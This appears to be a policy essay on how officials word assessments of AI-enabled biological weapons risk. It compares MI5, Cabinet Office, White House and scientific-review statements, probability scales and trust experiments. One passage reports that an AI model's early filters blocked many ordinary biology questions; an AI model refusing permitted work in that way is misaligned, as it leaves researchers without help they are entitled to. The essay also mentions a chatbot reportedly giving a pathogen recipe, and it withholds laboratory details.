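In the same speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, whose job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". It draws on staff from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. According to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, the centre will assess threats and help rank them, but ministers will decide how to respond.

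MI5 already houses two such bodies. One assesses terrorism, and MI5's *about us* page describes it as independent. The other, which dates from 2017, covers threats from foreign states. Its officers come from many departments and it answers to a board of senior officials, but MI5's *Joint State Threats Assessment Team* says the head of MI5 has ultimate responsibility for it.

The new centre could combine what intelligence officers know about who wants to attack with the AI Security Institute's knowledge of what AI models can do. An estimate of risk needs both, and few organisations have access to both. By December 2025, the institute had reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria.

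But a single version can also hide disagreement. Ministers who hear one agreed view won't know whether every expert accepted it or half of them thought the danger ten times greater. The American estimate of 2002 was also a joint product, but agencies usefully recorded their dissents in the classified text. It would be safer for the centre to give ministers one document that includes the disagreements.

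McCallum also said that MI5 teams who try to look five years ahead are finding that AI shortens those periods, according to El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic report based on Politico's coverage. He was speaking of Britain's adversaries in general, so his remark is not a forecast about biological weapons.

### Other British statements

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), announced the day before McCallum spoke, concentrates on cyber attacks and on AI agents that act with little supervision. Someone who heard both announcements could reasonably wonder whether the government as a whole considered biology its greatest concern, or whether only MI5 did.

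The government focused on biology eleven days after the speech, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It wrote that more capable AI systems "create new biological risks and could lower barriers to harmful activity", but did not say whose barriers, by how much or what evidence it had. The new laboratory has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as access to their models. It will start by working on earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. These would be useful against natural diseases too, so the case for the laboratory doesn't depend much on the exact size of the AI risk. Such a vague description of the risk would be a much weaker basis for restricting research than for funding the laboratory.

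The AI Security Institute worded its warning about a different danger, that AI will outrun human control, more carefully. In a letter that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the institute wrote "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes this in full, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute believes it "though is not certain". This makes the institute seem considerably more confident, because people are "not certain" of almost everything.

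### What the scientific reviews found

Panels of scientists have given more detail about biology. In March 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on biological tools that the Defense Department had commissioned under President Joe Biden. According to Sundaram's summary, the committee thought current or near-term tools could help design molecules, including toxins. It judged that the tools of the time could not modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful or design a new virus, and it knew of no datasets that could train a model to do so. It added that better tools would not necessarily make it easier to turn a computer design into a physical product.

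This judgement is more useful than a general warning because later events can test it. The committee also recommended watching for particular changes, such as a new dataset that might make a dangerous ability possible. Six months later, researchers announced the 16 AI-designed bacteriophages. Whether these phages contradict the committee depends on what counts as new, but they were a good reason to revisit the judgement much sooner than such a committee normally would.

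The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an independent review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general models as well as biological tools. It expresses confidence about some capabilities, such as troubleshooting virology protocols, but uncertainty about what these mean for real attacks. It also acknowledges, with unusual frankness, that existing tests may overstate or understate the risk, though this leaves a minister with little idea of how large the risk might be.

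Reviews of this kind also age quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models made in 2022. The report appeared seven months after the meeting. It advises policymakers to avoid overconfidence in either direction, since an impressive answer from a model may not work in a laboratory, and today's obstacles may not last.

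### What American officials have said

The White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed stronger screening of DNA orders and government testing of advanced models. It did not estimate how likely misuse was.

Trump's more recent remarks have been about AI in general. The Associated Press reports that in September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He was dismissing international controls, and we can't infer anything specific about his view of biological weapons from the remark. The Commerce Department's reported intervention over Anthropic's Fable suggests more concern within his government. The Associated Press also notes that the American body that tests advanced AI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This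 limits how much evidence the government can produce itself.

Some warnings reach officials in private. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to officials next to the White House in 2023. The tubes held ingredients that he said could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Like Powell's vial, the tubes made a danger vivid without adding evidence that it was likely. The officials would have learned more if he had compared the chatbot's recipe with what he could have found on the internet and explained how hard the ingredients would be to assemble.

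### The statements side by side

The table lists the information each statement gives about biological misuse of AI. "Not given" means the statement leaves the point out.

| Statement | What it asserts | Actors | Period | Evidence | Likelihood and confidence | What would change the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 speech, October 2025 | AI is already used in attempts at "weapons research"; nothing on biology | Would-be terrorists | Present | Not given | Not given | Not given |
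| MI5 speech and answers, October 2026 | AI could change the stakes on biological weapons; "not yet realised" | Low-skilled terrorists; nobody named for new pathogens | Not given | Terrorists' long interest in such weapons | "Greatest weight", but no likelihood or confidence | Failure of safeguards would raise the risk |
| Cabinet Office, October 2026 | AI creates new biological risks and could lower barriers | Not given | Not given | Not given | "Could" | Not given |
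| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI could open new pathways to harmful pathogens | "Malicious actors" | Not given | Not given | "Could" | Not given |
| National Academies, March 2025 | Tools can help design toxins but not new viruses | Not the focus | Current and near-term tools | Scientific literature | Firm on abilities; no likelihood of attack | New datasets and abilities |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Models do some expert tasks well; effect on real attacks unclear | Novices and experts, with the balance in dispute | Mainly current models | Published tests and studies | No likelihood; low confidence that tests measure the risk | Better studies, but no specified result |

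None of these sources gives a probability that someone will use AI in a biological attack. The two scientific reviews provide the strongest evidence but say little about who would attack. MI5 names a type of attacker but leaves out the time period, the likelihood and nearly all the evidence. The Cabinet Office and the White House describe only a general possibility, which would be true whether the chance were one in ten or one in a million. Only the National Academies committee named developments that should prompt a new assessment.

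A statement can fill in every column and still be false. In 2002 the American agencies named a country, described its weapons in the present tense and stated their confidence, but they relied on flawed evidence that outsiders could not see.

### What officials cannot show

Some of the gaps in MI5's statements are unavoidable. An intelligence agency can't identify an informant, reveal how it intercepted a message or describe an ongoing investigation. McCallum said in 2025 that he could not itemise MI5's latest disruptions of Russian plots. Foreign partners may also restrict what an agency can share or even check, as the Germans did with Curveball. Explaining exactly how an AI model helped someone plot a biological attack might also help the next plotter.

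Publicity can also encourage attackers. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address* (2020), McCallum warned that too much noise about threats risks "giving oxygen to those who mean us harm". It's hard to predict how would-be attackers will interpret a public warning. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, for example, thought American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick.

But secrecy explains only some of the gaps. McCallum could give a rough likelihood and time frame without exposing a source. He could also say whether his concern rests mainly on secret intelligence or on published tests of AI models, and whether the intelligence comes from several independent sources or only one. Readers of the 2002 estimate would have learned more from that last detail than from the words "high confidence".

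Companies sometimes have more freedom to publish than governments. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the users in Anthropic's five cases of possible biological misuse had hidden which countries they were in. The company could describe the conversations without being sure who was behind them, whereas an intelligence agency might be able to identify the users but not disclose who they were.

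The experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting suggested giving general findings to the public and sensitive details to a smaller group through protected channels. This would let someone outside the agency check the reasoning. It works only if the smaller group includes people who are free to disagree and can see where each report came from. Many readers of the intelligence on Iraq lacked that information about sources.

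Without such checks, people have to judge a secret warning largely by the record of whoever gives it. McCallum acknowledged in 2025 that the courts had justly criticised MI5, and said that a secret agency has an additional duty to meet high standards in what it tells the courts. False alarms can also reduce trust. The American BioWatch programme, which tests city air for biological agents, repeatedly raised the alarm over harmless, naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that this undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response.

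## Should uncertainty be put in words or in numbers?

Assessors should usually give both words and numbers, with the number next to the word every time. Readers interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently, and in most experiments giving a numerical range reduced trust slightly or not at all. But the official scales that tie words to numbers work best for chances between about 5% and 95%. Most estimates of a biological catastrophe in a given year are below 1%, where a single word can cover risks that differ a thousandfold.

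### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his answer, about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, jolted the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

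Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so they had approved the same phrase while holding very different judgements. It was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same problem.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of terms. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so their final version had five: "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%). They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

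Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and won't notice a careful choice of term. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a CIA history.

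### Three official scales

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists now use scales much like Kent's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) includes the American scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British "probability yardstick" appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses the scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

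| US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
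| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The scales that assign words to probabilities don't match. An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's bands also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is "unlikely" too.

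The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. But Dhami (2018) found that analysts use a wide variety of terms, not just the official ones, and may give some official terms a different meaning. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says that there is rarely time to distinguish seven grades of probability in a phone call to an official.

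### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. IPCC authors judge confidence from the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and from how far experts agree. They express it on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues say that nobody should read these levels as probabilities.

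The IPCC separates the two because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% annual chance to each of two events (the figures are invented). One is a leak from a certain type of laboratory, and the assessor has records of 10 leaks in 1,000 laboratory-years. The other is a successful AI-enabled attack, which has never happened. Here the 1% is a judgement that the assessor thinks deserves as much weight as ten years of records, which is like having seen 0.1 attacks in ten years. A standard way to update each estimate is to add the new events and years to the old ones. If each event then happens once in the next year of observation, the estimates become:

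- Leak: (10 + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) = 1.1%
- Attack: (0.1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) = 10%

Ten years with neither event would barely move the leak estimate, from 1% to 0.99%, but would halve the attack estimate to 0.5%.

If officials had to choose a safeguard today and could learn nothing more, both estimates would justify the same spending against the same loss. Confidence matters for other decisions, such as how soon to review the estimate, whether to pay for research first and whether to prefer a safeguard that is easy to undo. The British guidance similarly describes confidence partly as how easily a judgement could change.

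ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "we have low confidence that an attack is very unlikely" to mean that an attack is fairly likely. Analysts also need to explain their confidence terms. The National Intelligence University lists the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among the estimates that used such terms without explaining them.

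IPCC authors generally give a likelihood for an event only when their confidence is high. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead when a quantity is poorly understood. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", because the phrase expresses a probability of around 50%. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes complaints that the IPCC's own authors applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

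### How readers interpret the words

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers use it. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a study that he and his colleagues ran in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each sentence was supposed to convey. Chance decided whether they saw the sentences with the IPCC's table alongside or with the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These are the shares of estimates that fell within the IPCC's bands:

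| Term | Separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Participants in every country read the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting the numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms, so a glossary at the back of a report is a poor substitute. But most estimates still fell outside the intended range. Some participants may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of what they thought the scientists meant.

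Budescu also recommends changing the bands to fit how people ordinarily use the terms. Bands based on Americans' usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's bands. The UK government says it did the same with its yardstick, using academic research to match the bands to how an average reader would understand each term.

When readers interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, they think a rare danger is more likely than the writer does. For example, someone who reads that an engineered epidemic is "very unlikely" may imagine a chance of 20% or 30%. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret a term differently depending on how large the possible consequences are, which is a particular problem when the subject is mass death.

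### The "realistic possibility" trap

On the British yardstick, "realistic possibility" means a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, but in ordinary English it can mean merely that something isn't fanciful. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, has used the term in public assessments of the war in Ukraine.

A scientist who thinks there is a 0.3% chance of a man-made epidemic next year might call it a realistic possibility. A British official who knows the yardstick would take that to mean a probability more than 130 times as high. The official term for 0.3% is "remote chance", which the scientist might reject as too dismissive for an event that could kill 100,000 people.

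Similar phrases, such as the "real possibility" in an open letter about biological risk, have no numerical definition. A reader can't safely use the yardstick to convert them to numbers, because the writers may not have known about it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts who use other probability terms to explain what they mean.

The UK government also tells analysts to avoid terms that imply a judgement without making it clear, such as "Y might happen". The Cabinet Office's statement that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity" would break this rule in an intelligence assessment, though the rule doesn't apply to press releases.

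### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text containing a figure about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

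| | Figure only | With a range | With a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled their four online experiments and measured each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 and trust in its source by only 0.03. In a further test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with or without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the statisticians.

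A vague hedge may damage trust more because it leaves readers unsure how wrong the figure could be. Some loss of trust isn't always bad, since people should rely less on a very uncertain figure. But when the only hedge was the word "estimated", readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

These experiments were about present and past facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended them to the COVID-19 pandemic. Its 10,519 participants in 12 countries were shown the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% around the central figure of 17% slightly lowered trust in the number but did not significantly lower trust in its source, while the verbal hedge lowered trust in both.

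A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths said they trusted scientists less than did people who saw one number.

False certainty can also reduce trust when the evidence changes. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues gave 328 British adults an imaginary government announcement about a vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). One group was told that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other was told that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally at first. After they read that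 the best research put the figure nearer 40%, the group given the confident version lost 0.34 standard deviations more trust than the other.

The true figure was also outside the cautious speaker's range, so both speakers were wrong, but the cautious one lost less trust. The range alone may not explain this result, because the two versions differed in other ways. The confident speaker promised that restrictions would end, while the cautious one said they might. The finding still matters for assessments of AI models, which go out of date quickly.

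Some verbal caveats may even increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of health research, describes an experiment in which students who read news articles about cancer studies trusted the scientists more when the scientists themselves acknowledged limitations. So the damage in the other experiments may come from vague hedging rather than from words as such. "We tested this on only eight people" is much more informative than "there is some uncertainty".

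There seems to be little direct research on how people interpret warnings about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The survey did not compare wordings, so it can't show whether numbers work better than words. But it suggests that people's numerical estimates of AI risk may change a lot depending on what they have just heard.

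### Where the scales fail

The official scales are of little use for probabilities far below 1%. The median outbreak forecast of 0.3% is below the lowest American band and inside the lowest British one. If the risk rose tenfold to 3%, a British analyst would still call it a "remote chance", so an official comparing the two assessments would see no change.

Governments care about such small probabilities. In the UK, a risk generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year to enter the national security risk assessment (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). The term "remote chance" covers everything from that threshold to 1 in 20, a 5,000-fold range.

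The choice of word also depends on the time period. A 0.3% annual chance adds up to about 11% over 40 years, so the same danger is a "remote chance" over one year and "highly unlikely" over 40. The second term sounds no more worrying than the first, although the probability is almost 40 times as high.

Some events have no base rate, meaning no record of how often they happen. Kent proposed calling them "possible" without saying how likely they are, which should prompt the reader to make contingency plans. He warned that this wouldn't work if analysts made readers less attentive by listing many unimportant possibilities. Developers have weakened "cannot rule out" in much the same way.

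Kent also knew that officials rarely accept "we can't estimate this". They tell analysts that the figure is essential for planning and threaten to ask someone less qualified. His office once had to produce tables about a foreign country's future nuclear weapons with almost no evidence. It called the figures assumptions and printed a warning across the tables in red, in case someone separated the tables from the text.

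Expert estimates are harder still to summarise when they differ by a factor of a hundred. If one expert puts the annual risk at 0.01% and another at 1%, the average is about 0.5% and the geometric mean, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, is 0.1%, but neither expert believes either figure. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that experts write down their own estimates before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident. Written estimates would have exposed the disagreement among Kent's colleagues before they published.

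### Ranges, comparisons, scenarios and open disagreement

A numerical range is the simplest alternative to a word. Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4% for an epidemic started by a very small group is far more informative than "remote chance". But a campaigner can quote only the top of the range and a sceptic only the bottom. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's prior beliefs affected how they interpreted a range, and recommend giving a central estimate with it. The widest range they tested, for a fall in unemployment, spanned about 13-fold. Righetti's spans 70-fold, and people might react quite differently to a range that wide.

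If even a range would be too precise, an assessor can give an order of magnitude, such as "nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100". The IPCC's guidance allows this if assessors explain their assumptions. An order of magnitude is too coarse to show whether a safeguard has halved the risk, but it would show a tenfold rise.

Comparisons help people who have no feeling for small numbers. A 0.3% annual chance is about one event every 330 years, and is 300 times the UK's threshold for including a risk in its national assessment. But the risks being compared are seldom alike. The 0.3% covers outbreaks anywhere in the world, including accidents, while the UK threshold concerns risks to one country. Comparing an expert's guess with a well-measured risk, such as death in a road accident, also makes the guess look better founded than it is.

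Scenarios avoid a single overall probability by describing what would follow if, say, a model could reliably guide beginners through laboratory work. They help officials plan and recognise what to watch for. However, a detailed story often feels more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. Kent noticed that analysts also use "if" to avoid making a judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing the condition and its consequence separately, so that readers can see when the consequence would be probable if the condition were met, but the condition itself isn't probable.

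The remaining option is to publish the disagreement. An assessor could write that a quarter of the experts put the risk below 0.005% and a quarter put it above 1%, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. This is more honest than reporting a median, but readers may choose whichever expert they already agree with, or conclude that nobody knows anything. Giving every view equal space can also make a fringe opinion look as if half the field holds it.

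An assessment is more useful if it explains why the experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Its author thinks this lack of knowledge affects how people judge the risk. But doubt about the risk may also explain the lack of knowledge, because people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. For biological risk, an assessor could ask each expert how many people would attempt an attack and how many of them would succeed, and publish those answers with the overall estimates so that readers could see whether the experts disagree about AI or about terrorists.

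## How should a policymaker word an assessment and explain precaution?

A policymaker should report what researchers tested and found, how likely the danger is, and how good the evidence is. They should explain any precaution separately, as a decision about whether the possible harm justifies the burden of acting. A government can admit that its evidence is weak and still act quickly if that burden is small compared with the loss the measure might prevent. Officials make a mistake when they exaggerate the evidence to justify a measure, or delay the measure because the evidence is weak.

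### What overstatement costs

Some of the burden of precaution falls on researchers. Claude Fable 5's first filters blocked plenty of ordinary biology questions, according to the Hindustan Times. Restricting biological data would affect even more people. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biology at RAND, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that biologists share data openly because they mainly want to make discoveries and save lives. She favours tiers of access that reserve the riskiest data for legitimate scientists, but those scientists would still face paperwork and delays.

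Overstatement can also affect what other governments do. Alex John London, in an essay in Paxton's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), argues that a state which believes AI can greatly strengthen a weapons programme may decide that the ban on biological weapons is no longer worth defending. It may also suspect that rivals who develop LLMs are breaking the ban. A state could react in either way even if the belief is false, and credible uncertainty alone may make a government feel it has to act first.

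Warnings can reach would-be attackers too. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a computer in Kabul that al-Qaeda's leaders had used, and later published some of its files in *The Atlantic*. One of them, a memo from April 1999, was written by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, to its military chief. It said that al-Qaeda became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying it feared that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. Al-Qaeda then started a small anthrax programme but, as far as anyone knows, never produced a weapon.

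The memo is one man's account of his own thinking, and al-Qaeda might have become interested in these weapons anyway. But Zawahiri was reacting to warnings about how easy the weapons were to make. An official who says that "anyone can now do this" encourages attackers, while saying that an engineered epidemic would be terrible tells them nothing new. By 2026 newspapers had printed so many warnings about AI and biology that one more general statement would probably make little difference, but a new claim that some particular route is easy could make a much larger one.

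### What dismissal costs

The main harm in dismissing a danger is lost time. The United States' attempts to control orders for synthetic DNA show how long a safeguard can take. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, showing that a person could obtain a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government.

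The White House issued a framework in April 2024 that tied research funding to buying DNA from suppliers that check their orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came in November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It will not take full effect until October 2027, 29 months after the order and 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. In the 18 months between the order and the replacement, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2.

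In announcing its August strategy against AI-enabled attacks, RAND (2026) argues that some safeguards will take years to build and test, so a government that waits until the danger is undeniable will not have them ready. The argument's strength is that it holds even if today's risk is very low, but it could also justify preparing for almost any danger someone can imagine. A sensible compromise is to start early on the slow steps that restrict nobody, such as writing standards and testing equipment, and to ask for better evidence before imposing restrictions.

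Officials who overstate the danger hear complaints from scientists and companies straight away, while those who dismiss it will usually look right for years, because large attacks are rare even if AI makes them more likely. An official who learns only from complaints will therefore drift towards dismissing the danger.

### Too loud or too quiet?

People who think the warnings are exaggerated often blame vague language. London complains that researchers announced "emergent abilities" in LLMs without making clear whether they meant an unexpected test score or a new kind of reasoning. He wants companies to submit such claims to rigorous testing before publicising them, particularly when they profit from selling the model. His technical doubts, such as whether LLMs can plan, are based on models that are now old, but his complaint about publicity is less dated. CNAS (2024) quoted Kamala Harris,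 then the US vice president, as saying that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and noted that an assessor would have to weigh many factors to judge whether such concerns were warranted.

Others think governments still aren't alarmed enough. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asserts that LLMs can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. A RAND commentary from February 2026 describes how rapidly AI "had collapsed the barriers" to devastating weapons, but its next paragraph says the barriers "have been lowered". Those claims are very different, because a lowered barrier may still stop nearly everyone.

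The two camps disagree less about the present than their language suggests. Guerra wants nine new kinds of safeguard, but she told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Much of the dispute seems to come from addressing different audiences, since London is thinking of governments that might be tempted by a weapons programme and RAND of those that have not built their defences. A statement that is calm about what AI can do today and urgent about how long safeguards take could serve both.

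### A form for a statement

A policymaker can start by sorting claims into what is known and what isn't. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina does this for general readers in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She lists AI's ability to speed up literature reviews and experiment design under "what we know". Under "what we don't know", she asks how much of the difficulty of making a pathogen comes from the knowledge required, and how much from the laboratory skill, equipment and time.

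But she also lists as known that some people are already trying to use AI to do harm. She bases this on Anthropic's five cases, although the company did not say that anyone in them intended harm. With only two headings, a plausible but unproven claim has no place of its own and can end up among the facts.

A fuller form has ten entries. The table below fills it in for two wrong headlines, using evidence from the Active Site trial, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the study of novices at a computer.

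| Entry | "AI does not help novices make viruses" | "AI can now help anyone make a bioweapon" |
|---|---|---|
| Models and date | Leading models of June to August 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026, for the test score; older models for the study of novices |
| Actors | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, working alone | The model by itself; 57 novices |
| What was tested | Three core laboratory tasks with a low-risk virus | Virology questions and other problems on a computer |
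| What was found | 4 of 77 succeeded with AI, 5 of 76 without | About 61% for the model, about 22% for experts; novices with AI were about four times as accurate |
| Likelihood | About 86% that AI helped at all, from an unplanned analysis | These tests give no likelihood of an attack |
| Confidence | Fairly high that 2025 models had no very large effect; low for current models | High in the test score; low in what it means for an attack |
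| Not tested | Current models, groups, experts, getting materials | Laboratory work, production, release |
| Who disagrees | Those who blame poor manual skill and those who blame the models' bad advice | Those who think the scores settle the matter and those who call it open |
| What would change the view | A large trial with current models that finds a clear benefit | A large trial with current models that rules out a meaningful benefit |
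| Withheld | Details of laboratory methods | Details of laboratory methods |

The first headline presents a null result from one summer as a permanent fact about AI. A better version would be "AI models from 2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in an eight-week laboratory trial". The year shows which models the finding covers. "No clear advantage" is appropriately weaker than "does not help", because the trial could not exclude a benefit of up to 2.6 times. The article's first paragraph should add that nobody has repeated the trial with newer models.

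The headline "AI can now help anyone make a bioweapon" overstates the evidence. "Anyone" is the least accurate word, because 144 of the 153 people in the trial failed to complete the core tasks even though the organisers gave them a laboratory and materials. "Make" covers production, which none of these studies tested, and a weapon also needs a means of spreading the agent. A fair replacement is "AI beats experts on virology questions, but nobody has shown that it gets beginners through the laboratory work". This should still worry readers. An editor could shorten the headline by stopping at the comma, which would be true but would leave out the more important half.

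### A statement for a minister

In the illustrative statement below, the panel of advisers, the 25–35% estimate and the review date are invented, and the other figures and findings are real.

> As of December 2026, we know of no case in which AI helped someone carry out a biological attack. The best AI models answer practical virology questions better than experts do, but a large trial in 2025 found no clear sign that the models of that time helped beginners finish laboratory work. Nobody has repeated the trial with current models. We think it is unlikely (25–35%) that current models would at least double the share of beginners who finish that work. Our confidence is low because this estimate relies on one trial of older models, and three of our twelve advisers think a doubling is more likely than not. We have not assessed how much AI would help trained biologists. Forecasters put the chance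 of a man-made outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage at about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. That figure includes accidents and outbreaks in which AI plays no part. We recommend a law requiring DNA suppliers to check their orders and customers. We expect this to be worth its cost even if AI adds nothing to the risk, and recommending it does not mean that we expect an attack. We will review this advice in June 2027, or sooner if a trial finds that current models at least double beginners' success rate. If a large trial rules out an effect of that size, we will lower our estimate. We have left out which pathogens concern us most and which suppliers have weak checks.

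The statement begins with "we know of no case" because an agency can vouch only for what it knows. The next three sentences give the most alarming finding and the most reassuring one together, so that no one can accuse the writer of hiding either. Each sentence also has to be true on its own, since a journalist may quote only one. The sentence about experts is the most likely to be quoted, so it specifies "practical virology questions".

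The assessment includes the British scale's range for "unlikely" and has a separate sentence for the confidence level. The 0.2% has no verbal label because "remote chance" would also cover a risk 20 times as high. The estimates about beginners and outbreaks are in separate paragraphs because a minister might otherwise assume that one follows from the other.

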